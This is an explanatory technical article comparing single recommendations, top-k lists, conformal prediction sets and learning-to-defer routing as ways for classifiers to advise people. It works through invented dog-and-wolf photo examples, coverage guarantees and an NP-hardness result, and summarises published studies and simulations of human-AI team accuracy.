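# Prediction sets compared with single recommendations, top-k lists and learning to defer

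## Four ways an AI classifier can advise a person

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, or labels. The case may be a chest X-ray, a photograph or a sentence from a contract, and the labels may be diseases, objects or types of name. In medicine, content moderation and many other fields, a person still gives the final answer for at least some cases and uses the classifier's output as advice. The system's designer has to choose what form that advice takes.

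Most of the research has focused on four forms of advice. A single recommendation, or top-1, is the label the classifier scores highest. A top-k list shows the k highest-scoring labels, with the same k for every case. A prediction set also lists candidate labels, but it is shorter when one label scores far above the rest and longer when several scores are close. Under learning to defer, also known as routing, the system assigns some cases to the AI alone and the rest to the person alone.

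A single label is quick to read, but it doesn't show how uncertain the classifier is, and a wrong label may lead the person to make the same mistake. A very long list nearly always contains the right answer but rules out few options. Deferral spares the person the easy cases, provided that the system can tell which cases are easy. Finding out which form gives the most accurate final answers requires a precise description of how each is produced.

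### The task

Each case has features x, such as the pixels of a photo, and exactly one true label y out of K possible labels. The classifier gives every label a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. They look like probabilities, and the examples below treat them that way. Neural networks usually produce these scores with the softmax function, which rescales the network's outputs but doesn't make them accurate as probabilities. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that labels with a softmax score of .70 need not be true 70% of the time.

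The person looks at the same case as the classifier and may know more about it. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, give the example of a radiologist who has the patient's medical records, while the classifier has only the X-ray. With such side information, an expert can outperform even the best possible classifier based on the input x alone.

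The running example uses three invented photos. For each photo, a classifier scored four possible labels (dog, wolf, coyote and fox) as follows.

| | Dog | Wolf | Coyote | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A | .95 | .03 | .01 | .01 |
| Photo B | .50 | .40 | .06 | .04 |
| Photo C | .30 | .28 | .26 | .16 |

### One label, or a list of fixed length

The single recommendation is "dog" for all three photos. A person who sees only that word cannot distinguish photo A, where the classifier gives the alternatives very low scores, from photo C, where dog scores only two hundredths higher than wolf. The person therefore has to judge case by case when to trust the advice. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (Straitouri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that a classifier's accuracy varies from case to case, and that nobody yet knows how to keep experts from misplacing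 their trust and doing worse than they would alone. Some designers print the score next to the label, which helps only to the extent that the score is accurate and the person can use it.

A top-2 list shows "dog, wolf" for every photo. The second entry is unnecessary for photo A. For photo C, the list omits coyote, which scores almost as high as wolf. The list is always the same length, so it shows alternatives but not how uncertain the classifier is.

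The coverage of a list is the share of cases in which the displayed labels include the true one. For a single recommendation, coverage is the classifier's accuracy. For a longer list, the designer chooses the number of labels, k, and measures coverage by running the classifier on labelled cases. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested a 2021 image classifier on photographs of household objects in 20 classes, taken from awkward angles. The top label was right for 83.3% of test images, and the top three included the right one for 95.0%. Because k is a whole number, the designer can choose the length of the list but can't set its coverage to a chosen level, such as 90%.

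### Sets with a chosen error rate

In conformal prediction, the designer instead chooses an error rate, α, first, and the method then works out how large each prediction set must be. The commonly used version is called split conformal prediction because it uses separate data to fit the classifier and to calibrate the sets. The form presented first in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) has four steps.

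1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each calibration case a score: 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to its true label. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take number ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ in the list as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is at or below the threshold.

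Suppose nine calibration photos have scores of .05, .08, .10, .15, .20, .30, .45, .75 and .90, and the designer accepts an error rate of α = .2. Since (9 + 1) × .8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, .75. A label enters the set if 1 minus its probability is at most .75, so its probability must be at least .25.

The same threshold produces sets of different sizes. Photo A's set has one label, dog, which makes it a singleton. Photo B's set has dog and wolf. Photo C's set has dog, wolf and coyote, but not fox, at .16.

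What the designer gets in return is an inequality:

P(true label in set) ≥ 1 − α

If no two scores tie, the probability also cannot exceed 1 − α by more than 1/(n + 1), so here it lies between .80 and .90. The result holds for any classifier, even a very bad one, because of a short argument about ranks that Hullman and colleagues set out in general form. If the new photo's true label were known, it would have a score too, making ten in all. If the ten photos came in no special order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. It falls at or below the eighth of the nine old scores exactly when it is among the lowest eight of the ten, and the chance of that is 8/10. The "n + 1" in the third step counts the new case along with the old ones.

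This argument doesn't depend on how good the classifier is, but a poor classifier produces larger sets. If its scores were pure noise, the sets would be useless random selections of labels, large enough to contain the true one at the chosen rate.

The argument makes one assumption, exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that this is weaker than the textbook assumption of independent draws from one distribution. It doesn't apply to the training data, which may come from a different source. But the calibration cases have to resemble the cases that come later. If all nine calibration photos show animals in daylight and the new one comes from a night camera, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each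 rank, and the 80% is no longer guaranteed. The same is true for any out-of-distribution case, meaning one unlike the cases used to train and calibrate the classifier.

Even when exchangeability holds, the inequality describes average coverage across cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Sets that always contain the true label for group A and never for group B have 90% coverage. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual case without assumptions about how the data arise. It is therefore a mistake to read photo C's set as having an 80% chance of containing the right animal. Hullman and colleagues find this mistake in applied papers, some of which describe conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. A team could do badly with sets that have the right overall coverage if most of the misses are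 singletons, which look the most certain. As one check, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend computing coverage separately for sets of different sizes.

The 80% coverage is also an average over possible collections of calibration photos. For any particular collection of nine photos, the long-run coverage is fixed and may differ a good deal from 80%. Across possible collections, it follows a Beta(8, 2) distribution, with a mean of .80 and a standard deviation of about .12, so roughly one collection in five would give coverage below 70%. More calibration data reduces this variation. With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 90%, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

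The first of two remaining design choices is the error rate, α. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) emphasise in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* that sets for different values of α are nested, because lowering α can only add labels. With the nine scores above, α = .1 moves the threshold to .90 and adds fox to photo C's set, which then contains all four labels and doesn't narrow the choice. Below α = .1, nine scores are too few to give a threshold, so every set contains every label. Raising α to .3 moves the threshold to .45, so only labels with a probability of at least .55 qualify. Photo A keeps its single label, but photos B and C get empty sets. An empty set cannot contain the true label, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez suggest that the system can offer the person the full list instead.

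The other choice is which score to use. One minus the probability of the true label gives the smallest sets on average, but these sets tend to miss the true label too often on hard groups of cases and too rarely on easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets instead add up the probabilities from the top label down to the true one. If the true label of photo B is wolf, the first score is .60 and the adaptive score is .50 + .40 = .90. The adaptive score can let many unlikely labels into the set. A regularised variant, RAPS, limits this, and experimenters have often used it when showing sets to people. The threshold and the guarantee work the same way for all three scores.

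### Leaving some cases to the person

Lists and sets give the person information about a case, while deferral determines who answers it. Classifiers that may decline to answer go back at least to a 1957 paper by Chow. In the classical version, known as rejection learning, each refusal carries a fixed penalty c, and the classifier answers only when it is at least 1 − c confident. With c = .3, it would answer photo A and refuse photos B and C, regardless of who would handle them next.

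*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) objected to rejection learning on the grounds that when a model refuses a case, someone else usually has to decide it, and that person has strengths and weaknesses. The paper describes a model trained to detect melanoma that does poorly on the non-pigmented kind. Rejection learning would have the model pass all such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer despite its low confidence, and where the doctor is especially good, it should pass cases on more readily. The paper proposed learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty for refusal with the loss that the actual decision-maker incurs on that case. It also proved that the two objectives coincide when the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case, which makes rejection learning a special case of learning to defer.

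Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form that most later work uses. There are two functions to learn. The classifier h(x) outputs a label, and the router r(x), which they call a rejector, outputs 0 if the AI is to answer and 1 if the person is. Writing m for the person's answer and 1{·} for an expression that equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, the loss is

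L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} · 1{m ≠ y} ]

This is the expected share of cases answered wrongly, whether by the classifier or the person. Two rules together minimise it. The classifier picks the most probable label, as it would if it worked alone, and the router defers when the probability that the person is right on a case with these features is at least as high as the probability of that label.

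To apply the rule to the photos, suppose that the person is right on 70% of photos like each of the three. Then the AI answers photo A, since .95 exceeds .70, and the person answers B and C. Now suppose that the person confuses dogs with wolves and is right on only 45% of photos like B. The AI should then answer B as well, even though its probability of being right is only .50. A fixed confidence threshold does not adjust to the person's accuracy on different kinds of photos.

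| Form of advice | Photo A | Photo B | Photo C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | dog | dog | dog |
| Top-2 list | dog, wolf | dog, wolf | dog, wolf |
| Conformal set, α = .2 | dog | dog, wolf | dog, wolf, coyote |
| Deferral, person right on 70% | AI answers "dog" | person answers unaided | person answers unaided |

In practice nobody knows the two probabilities, and the system has to learn from records of past cases that contain the features, the true label and the person's answer. The loss above is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between 0 and 1. Mozannar and Sontag get around this by treating "defer" as one more label, so that the network has K + 1 outputs, and by training on a smooth substitute:

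−log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

The first term of the substitute loss rewards a high score for the true label, and the second rewards a high score for deferring, but only on cases that the person got right. Minimising this loss over all possible functions provably gives the best rule for the original loss.

A simpler method trains the classifier first, without considering the person, and then fits the router. Mozannar and Sontag construct a case where this works poorly. The data contain two groups, the expert handles the larger one perfectly, and the classifier can draw only a straight boundary. When the classifier is trained alone, it fits neither group well. Training it together with the router sacrifices accuracy on the expert's group so that it fits the other one well. Charusaie and colleagues later bounded the worst-case loss from training in stages and showed that it shrinks as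 the classifier becomes more flexible relative to the router. Training in stages also has the advantage that the first stage can use the many cases with no recorded human answer.

Both recipes usually treat the person's skill as fixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study in which the specificity of 197 radiologists (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. A router trained on the early-morning readings would send too many cases to radiologists in the late morning. The paper's method gives the router a running record of the person's recent correct and incorrect decisions.

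### Whether the person may leave the list

A person given a prediction set either must choose a label from it (strict use) or may choose any label (lenient use). Straitouri and colleagues proposed strict use because it removes the need to judge when to trust the classifier. They compare it to aircraft controls that stop a pilot from taking certain actions in normal flight but that the pilot should be able to override in an emergency.

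Under strict use, if the set lacks the true label, the final answer is wrong, however much the person knows. For example, if photo C shows a fox, a person under strict use with α = .2 cannot choose that label. Leaving empty sets aside, team accuracy therefore cannot exceed coverage. Lenient use removes this limit, but good performance then depends on the person judging when to choose a label outside the set, which brings back a version of the problem that sets were supposed to solve.

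A strict singleton leaves the person nothing to decide, so the AI has in effect answered photo A. A strict set that contains every label amounts to no advice. Straitouri and colleagues note that the best conformal system can therefore be the same as the best routing system, if it produces only singletons and full sets. A single recommendation makes sense as advice only under lenient use, since strict use would turn it into full automation. Designers can also combine the forms explicitly. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) describes an assistant that outputs one label, a set or a notice of deferral, depending on the case.

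### Measuring the team

Team accuracy is the share of all cases in which the final answer is right, whoever gave it. Under deferral it therefore includes the cases that no person ever saw. Comparing it with the person's unaided accuracy shows whether the advice helped. A stricter standard is complementarity, where the team is more accurate than the person alone and also more accurate than the AI alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write it as two inequalities, with F for the final answer, H for the person's own judgment and A for the AI's:

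P(F correct) > P(H correct) and P(F correct) > P(A correct)

The second inequality is often harder to meet. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies in which AI advice with explanations had raised human accuracy, and found that in nearly all of them the AI alone was more accurate than the team. In one study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, the team 74.6% and the AI alone 87.0%. The pattern also holds well beyond advice with explanations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, found that teams on average did better than the unaided person but worse than the better of the two partners.

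A person and an AI working together beat the AI alone only if the person corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce by overruling its right answers. Likewise, the team beats the person alone only if the AI corrects more of the person's errors than it introduces. Two partners who are each right 80% of the time and fail on the same cases cannot correct each other's errors. Bansal and colleagues point out that even a much weaker partner can be valuable if its errors are independent.

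Hullman and colleagues object to accuracy as a measure because it counts all errors equally, even though missing a melanoma does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary test. It also penalizes a doctor who sensibly chose the most likely diagnosis for a patient who turned out to have a rarer one. The objection is sound for medicine in particular, but most of the comparative experiments report accuracy, so the comparison has to start there.

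Researchers also measure outcomes other than accuracy. Cresswell and colleagues timed participants' answers because a list might speed people up by narrowing the options or slow them down by giving them more to read. Babbar and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 10, their trust in the model, the usefulness of its output and their confidence in their own answers. Such ratings can rise while accuracy stays the same, so they are not a substitute for measuring it.

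The share of cases that a person must handle matters most for routing. Lists and sets under lenient use leave every case to the person, whereas a router takes some away, and a hospital with too few radiologists may value that more than a percentage point of accuracy. Mozannar and Sontag account for this by adding a penalty to the loss each time the system consults the person. With a penalty of .10, the router defers only if the person's chance of being right exceeds the top label's probability by at least .10. If the person is right on 55% of photos like B, the router would send them B without the penalty, but with it the AI keeps the photo and answers "dog".

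## Theory when the person must choose from the set

When the person must choose from the set, a set with one label hands the decision to the AI, and a set with every label leaves it to the person. Full automation and unaided work therefore correspond to the smallest and largest possible prediction sets. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) describes a system that covers this range with one threshold. When the threshold is 0, every set contains only the top label. When it is 1, every set contains all the labels, and the paper treats the person as working alone.

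Choosing a form of advice then means choosing which set to show for each case. If several premises hold, well-chosen sets therefore perform at least as well as the alternatives, but those premises may fail in practice.

### The containment argument

A policy is a rule that picks a set for each case. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) write g(S | x) for the probability that the person answers correctly when the system shows the set S for a case with features x. A policy's team accuracy is the average of g over all cases.

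Each of the other forms of advice limits the sets that the designer may pick:

- Top-1 always shows the top label and nothing else.
- A top-k list always shows the k highest-scoring labels.
- Deferral shows either a singleton, when the AI answers, or the full list, when the person does.

A designer who may pick any non-empty set can copy all of these policies and can also use sets that none of them allows. The best set policy is therefore at least as accurate as the best policy of each other kind. For deferral, the comparison on a single case is

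max over all sets S of g(S | x) ≥ max{ g(top label only | x), g(all labels | x) }

The right-hand side is what an ideal router achieves on that case. The inequality holds for every case, so it also holds on average.

"At least as accurate" allows a tie. With only two labels, such as disease present and disease absent, a tie is certain, because the only non-empty sets are the two single labels and the full list, and a router already has those options. Sets can beat deferral only when there are three or more labels, and only on cases where a set of intermediate length does better than both a single label and the full list.

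### When two labels beat one

To see when that happens, suppose that when the set contains the true label, the person's success rate depends only on the number of labels in the set. Let h₂ be the rate for two labels, h₃ the rate for three, and so on. The rate is 1 for a single label, because the person must choose it, and h_K for all K labels, which is the person's unaided accuracy. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely labels.

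A singleton is right with probability p₁. With two labels, the true one must be among them, which has probability p₁ + p₂, and the person must then pick it. Two labels therefore beat one when

(p₁ + p₂)h₂ > p₁

Rearranging gives p₂h₂ > p₁(1 − h₂). The left side is the gain from cases where the second label is true and the person picks it, and the right side is the loss from cases where the top label is true but the person picks the second.

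Dividing through gives the condition under which showing the second label helps: p₂/p₁ must exceed (1 − h₂)/h₂. If the person is right 90% of the time when choosing between two labels, the second label must be more than one ninth as likely as the first. At 75%, it must be more than a third as likely. At 50%, it would have to be more likely than the top label, which is impossible, so a person who can only guess between the two never gains from seeing both.

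### When a short list beats deferral

A router can also give the case to the person, so beating the top label is not enough. Two labels beat the best deferral decision when

(p₁ + p₂)h₂ > max(p₁, h_K)

The new requirement is that p₁ + p₂ exceeds h_K/h₂. Removing labels makes the choice easier but sometimes removes the right answer, so the gain from an easier choice must outweigh the loss from missing answers. If the person's accuracy is .70 unaided (h_K) and .90 between two labels that include the true one (h₂), the two labels must contain the true one with probability at least .78. The same test applies to longer sets, with the sum of the top k probabilities in place of p₁ + p₂ and h_k in place of h₂.

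Deferral is the best set policy overall when no set of intermediate length passes this test on any case. This can happen when the classifier is either nearly certain or nearly uninformative on every case. It can also happen when narrowing the list doesn't help the person, so that h₂, h₃ and the rest all equal h_K. Any intermediate set then only adds the risk of excluding the correct label.

Straitouri and colleagues noted that the best conformal system may match the best routing system for some classifiers, data distributions and conformal scores, but they don't say how common this is. One of their simulations includes a person who benefits from a shorter list only when it is a correct singleton. With accurate classifiers, this person still did better with the system than alone because many sets were correct singletons. That gain comes from automation, so a good router could have produced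 it too.

Narrowing is likely to help least when sets are long. On a task with 100 image labels, Babbar and colleagues found that a classifier with about 65% accuracy produced sets of more than 15 labels for 20% of the images, and they suggested deferring the cases with the largest sets to an expert. Under strict use, deferring a case means replacing its long set with the full list. This improves accuracy whenever the long set's chance of containing the true label is below h_K/h_k.

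### The three photos

In the example of the dog-like animal photos, much depends on the person's success rates. Suppose the person chooses correctly at rates of 1, .9, .8 and .7 when the truth is in a set of one, two, three or four labels. The accuracy of each list is then the probability that it contains the truth multiplied by the success rate for its length.

| | Top label | Top two | Top three | All four |
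|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A | .950 | .882 | .792 | .700 |
| Photo B | .500 | .810 | .768 | .700 |
| Photo C | .300 | .522 | .672 | .700 |
| Mean | .583 | .738 | .744 | .700 |

The best router chooses between the first and last columns. As before, it assigns photo A to the AI and B and C to the person, for a mean of .783. The best set policy can use any column, so it shows two labels for photo B and reaches .820. The whole advantage of sets over deferral comes from photo B, where the classifier has narrowed the answer to dog or wolf but no further.

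The conformal sets with α = .2 contain one, two and three labels, and score .811. The set for photo C excludes fox, and the person would do slightly better on that photo with no labels excluded. Setting α = .1 adds fox to that set and makes the conformal sets the best sets.

Now suppose shorter lists help less, with rates of 1, .75, .72 and .70. The person still does just as well alone as before.

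| Policy | Rates 1, .9, .8, .7 | Rates 1, .75, .72, .70 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 (AI alone) | .583 | .583 |
| Top-2 | .738 | .615 |
| Top-3 | .744 | .670 |
| Full list (person alone) | .700 | .700 |
| Best deferral | .783 | .783 |
| Conformal sets, α = .2 | .811 | .743 |
| Conformal sets, α = .1 | .820 | .775 |
| Best sets | .820 | .783 |

Deferral is now the best policy. On photo B, a set of two labels scores .90 × .75 = .675 and a set of three scores .96 × .72 = .691, both below the .700 of the person alone. The containment argument still holds, because the best sets are the ones that deferral uses. But the conformal sets with α = .2, which were almost three points above deferral, are now four points below it, although neither the classifier nor the person's unaided skill has changed.

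A conformal system can also route cases between the AI and the person. With α = .3, it reproduces the best deferral policy if it replaces the empty sets for photos B and C with the full list. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) proposes a more direct method, which accepts a singleton as the AI's answer and can pass other cases to an expert. Applying this method to the α = .2 sets, with the person answering B and C unaided, also gives .783.

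All these figures assume that success depends only on the size of the set, but it also depends on which labels the set contains. Accounting for this greatly changes how good conformal sets can be.

### Strict use and the full list

The argument depends on strict use because a singleton is equivalent to an answer from the AI only if the person can't overrule it. If they can, the accuracy on photo A could be above or below .95. The .583 for top-1 in the table is the accuracy of the AI alone. It doesn't measure the accuracy of a person who treats "dog" as a suggestion and can disagree, which is how single recommendations usually work. The containment argument therefore doesn't establish that prediction sets beat ordinary advice with one label.

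At the other extreme, the full list has to be equivalent to no advice. This is plausible for four labels in alphabetical order, but less so if the system sorts the list by score, which reveals its first choice, or if there are thousands of labels and an unaided person would have recalled the answer rather than searched for it. A person who sees the full list may also infer that the AI is unsure. They can infer the same when a router defers a case to them, so the comparison is fair only if they get the same information either way.

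Writing g(S | x) also assumes that the person's answer depends on the case and the set but not on the policy that produced the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez make this assumption in their causal model, where a person gives the same answer under any two systems that would show them the same set for the same case. But someone who has just confirmed fifty singletons might pay less attention to the next full list than someone whose router sends only hard cases. If so, a system that copied the router's sets would not match its accuracy.

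The argument also covers only one person. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) defines a version of deferral in which the system can return any of n labels or pass the case to any of several experts. Choosing a set for one fixed person does not include the option of asking someone better suited to the case. To include that option, the designer has to choose the people as well as the set. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) studies one such combination and gives conditions under which selecting several experts to work from conformal sets is better than letting them choose from all the labels. Its selection method also outperformed a similar one based on top-k lists.

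### Goals other than accuracy

Requiring a person to choose from the set can turn a right answer into a wrong one, when the set leaves out a label that the person would have chosen correctly alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm. If a person who picks the true label from a larger set would also pick it from a smaller one that still contains it, the harm is the share of cases where the person is right alone and the set excludes the true label.

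For the three photos, with a person who is right 70% of the time alone, this harm is 7.2% for the α = .2 sets, 3.5% for the most accurate sets and 1.2% for the best deferral policy. A hospital that allowed at most 3% would have to reject the most accurate sets but could accept deferral. An even better option would be to add coyote to photo B's set, which lowers the harm to 2.1% and leaves accuracy at .806. In the same paper's simulations with noisy photographs, the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy also exceeded a 1% limit on harm.

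This example suggests that the containment argument doesn't need accuracy as the goal. It holds for any goal that assigns a value to showing a given set for a given case, including one that weights errors by their seriousness. It also holds under a limit on harm, as long as the same limit applies to every policy. The best set can change with the goal and the limit. Accounting for human effort takes more care, because a router saves the person's time on the cases that the AI answers, and a set policy matches that saving only if singletons are accepted without anyone confirming them.

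### Knowing how people choose

To find the best set for photo B, the designer must know how often the person would choose correctly from each possible set. To build a router, the designer needs only the person's unaided accuracy, which can be estimated from records of past work. Those records don't show how accurate the same person would be with fewer options.

In the photo example, a designer who wrongly assumes the higher success rates would show two labels for photo B and score .775, slightly below the .783 from deferral. The opposite mistake lowers the score more, since a designer who uses deferral when the higher rates are true gets .783 instead of .820. The containment argument compares the best possible policies, but a designer working from estimates can do better or worse than deferral.

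One solution is to predict the missing success rates from unaided answers. Straitouri and colleagues use a multinomial logit model, a standard model of how people choose among options, and fit it to a confusion matrix, which records how often the person gives each answer for each true label. Write C(a, y) for the share of cases with true label y in which the unaided person answers a. When the set contains y, the model predicts

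P(correct | y, S) = C(y, y) / Σ C(a, y), summing over the labels a in S

Suppose that an unaided person who sees a dog says dog 70% of the time, wolf 20%, coyote 5% and fox 5%. If the set contains only dog and wolf, the predicted success rate is .70/.90, or 78%. If it contains only dog and fox, the rate is .70/.75, or 93%. Both sets contain two labels, but the second rate is higher because that set excludes wolf, the person's most common error.

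The model assumes that removing an option does not change the person's relative preference between the remaining ones. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that people have violated this assumption in many experiments. For example, adding fox to a set containing dog and wolf could change how a person weighs dog against wolf.

Another solution is to test different sets on real people. This is practical for conformal sets because m calibration cases can produce only m different thresholds. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used 120 calibration images, so they had at most 120 systems to compare. They also used each answer to evaluate many thresholds, by assuming that a person who found the true label in one set would have found it in any smaller set that contained it.

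Searching over arbitrary sets is a much bigger task. The images had 16 possible labels, so each image has 65,535 non-empty sets, most of which are not nested inside one another. De Toni and colleagues leave searching them without a model of the person to future work.

### Where conformal sets fall short of the best sets

Standard conformal methods add labels in order of the classifier's scores. This order is right if success depends only on the size of the set, because the k most likely labels are then the best k to show. It can be wrong when the person finds some pairs of labels harder to tell apart than others.

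Photo B, from the earlier example, has probabilities of .50 for dog, .40 for wolf, .06 for coyote and .04 for fox. Suppose a person cannot tell dogs from wolves and guesses between them, but makes no other mistakes. Alone, this person is right with probability .45 + .06 + .04 = .55, and the AI alone is right with probability .50. Showing the person only dog and wolf is worse than either, at .45, because they must still guess between the two. The best set is dog, coyote and fox, which scores .60. It leaves out wolf, the second most likely label, so the person is right whenever the animal is a dog.

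No threshold on the classifier's scores can produce that set, because any threshold low enough to include coyote, at .06, also includes wolf, at .40. Deferral cannot produce it either, and its best result here is .55. Optimal sets therefore beat deferral in this example, but conformal sets do not.

De Toni and colleagues prove the point with a similar example. Three labels have probabilities of .40, .35 and .25. When label 1 is true, the person picks at random among all three. When label 2 or 3 is true, the person is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks label 1. The results for the relevant sets follow.

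| Set shown | Chance that it contains the truth | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .40 | .40 |
| 1, 2 | .75 | .41 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | .49 |
| 2, 3 | .60 | .60 |

A conformal predictor that ranks labels by their probabilities can show only the first three sets or an empty one, so its best accuracy is .49. The best set excludes the most likely label and reaches .60. The classifier's probabilities are exactly right in this example, so better calibration would not close the gap. De Toni and colleagues conclude that, for many data distributions, no conformal predictor with the usual scores produces the best sets.

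Straitouri and colleagues had already sketched a variant that can drop the top label. It uses two thresholds instead of one, excluding labels with unusually high probabilities as well as those with probabilities that are too low. They suggest it for classifiers with modest accuracy, which sometimes assign high probability to a wrong label. The variant still does not account for which labels a person confuses.

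A single threshold can also fail to give the best set for every case, even when success depends only on set size. Suppose the higher success rates apply, and the label probabilities are .80, .09, .06 and .05 for one photo and .48, .40, .105 and .015 for another. A set of two labels is best for both photos, but no single threshold can include the label at .09 on the first and exclude the label at .105 on the second. Using a single threshold here lowers the chance of success by less than half a percentage point on either photo, far less than ignoring the person's confusions did in the previous examples.

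### How hard it is to find the best sets

The designer could build the person's mistakes into the conformal score. De Toni and colleagues show that this cannot fully close the gap in general, because finding the best set is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every instance of such a problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

The proof restates the maximum clique problem, one of the standard hard problems in computer science, as a question about prediction sets. Each node in a network is a label, and a line joins two labels if the person never confuses them. All labels are equally likely. If every pair of labels in a set is joined, the person never makes a mistake when the true label is in the set, so the person's accuracy with that set is the number of labels it contains divided by the total number of labels. The best set then corresponds to the largest group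 of nodes that are all joined to one another, which is what the maximum clique problem asks for.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee accuracy within a factor substantially better than L of the best possible for every instance, where L is the number of labels. Automating every case by predicting the most likely label already achieves a factor of L, because that label has a probability of at least 1/L.

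These results concern the worst case as the number of labels grows. With four labels, a computer can check all 15 sets instantly, and the 65,535 sets for 16 labels are still manageable. For tasks of that size, the main difficulty is finding out the person's success rates. With hundreds of labels, checking every set is infeasible even if the designer knows those rates exactly.

### A greedy method

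De Toni and colleagues propose a faster method, which needs the classifier's probabilities and the person's confusion matrix. It uses the multinomial logit model to estimate how accurately the person would choose from each set it considers.

1. Rank the labels from most to least likely.
2. In round k, allow only the top k labels and start with an empty set.
3. Add the label that increases the estimated accuracy most, or reduces it least, and repeat until the set contains all k labels.
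4. After all the rounds, return the set with the highest estimated accuracy found at any point.

Every round ends with the complete top-k list, so the method considers every set that an ordinary conformal predictor could show, and the set it chooses must have an estimated accuracy at least as high as any of them. The method considers the top label alone in round 1 and the full list in the last round, so its estimated accuracy is also at least as high as that of top-1, every top-k list and the best deferral decision.

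The guarantee allows for ties and applies only to the estimate, so real people may behave differently. For the person who confuses dogs with wolves, the greedy method finds the best set. It starts with dog, adds coyote and then fox, and records an accuracy of .60 for that set before adding wolf. In the three-label example, however, it misses the best set because every round begins with label 1, the best single label, and the method cannot remove a label. It returns the full list, with an accuracy of .49, the same as the best conformal set and the best deferral decision.

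### Simulations of the greedy method

De Toni and colleagues compared greedy sets with conformal sets in simulations, first on artificial tasks with ten labels. They trained one logistic regression model as the classifier and a second to stand in for the person, adding noise to one of the second model's informative inputs. They tested all 16 combinations of four levels of task difficulty and four levels of noise. For conformal prediction, they tried four scores, each with the value of α that performed best on the test data.

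Greedy sets gave the highest accuracy in all 16 combinations, 0.9 to 4.8 percentage points higher than the best conformal sets. When the classifier was right about 70% of the time and the simulated person alone was right 69.3% of the time, accuracy was 80.4% with the best conformal sets and 82.4% with greedy sets. With the same classifier and a simulated person who alone was right 38.2% of the time, accuracy was 73.4% and 78.2%, respectively. On tasks with 25 or 50 labels, the largest advantage of greedy sets was 9.6 points.

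The greedy sets did better because of the labels they left out. In one setting that De Toni and colleagues examined closely, greedy sets were larger overall than conformal sets but two to three times less likely to contain both the true label and the label that the person most often mistook for it.

Coverage was a poor guide to accuracy. On the hardest task with the least noisy person, the conformal sets based on the simplest score contained the correct answer 63.7% of the time and led to 34.0% accuracy. The greedy sets contained it 50.2% of the time but led to 36.4% accuracy. This supports a suggestion by Hullman and colleagues to reverse the usual priorities by first setting the requirements that matter to the decision maker and then maximising coverage within them. Straitouri and colleagues note that their method for finding the most accurate threshold doesn't use the conformal guarantee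 and would work with other families of sets.

The second group of simulations used 1,200 photographs from 16 classes, with each photograph distorted at four levels of noise. The classifier was VGG-19, a 2014 network design, fine-tuned on the task. Real people had labelled the images unaided, and the researchers used the confusion matrix from those labels to simulate how a person would choose from each set.

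| Image noise | Person alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

Both kinds of sets achieved complementarity at every noise level. They differed by at most 1.4 points, much less than either's gain over the classifier alone. For tasks like this one, conformal sets with a well-chosen threshold appear to provide most of the benefit that strict sets can offer. The greedy method also matched an exhaustive search on these images, so the worst-case difficulty did not arise.

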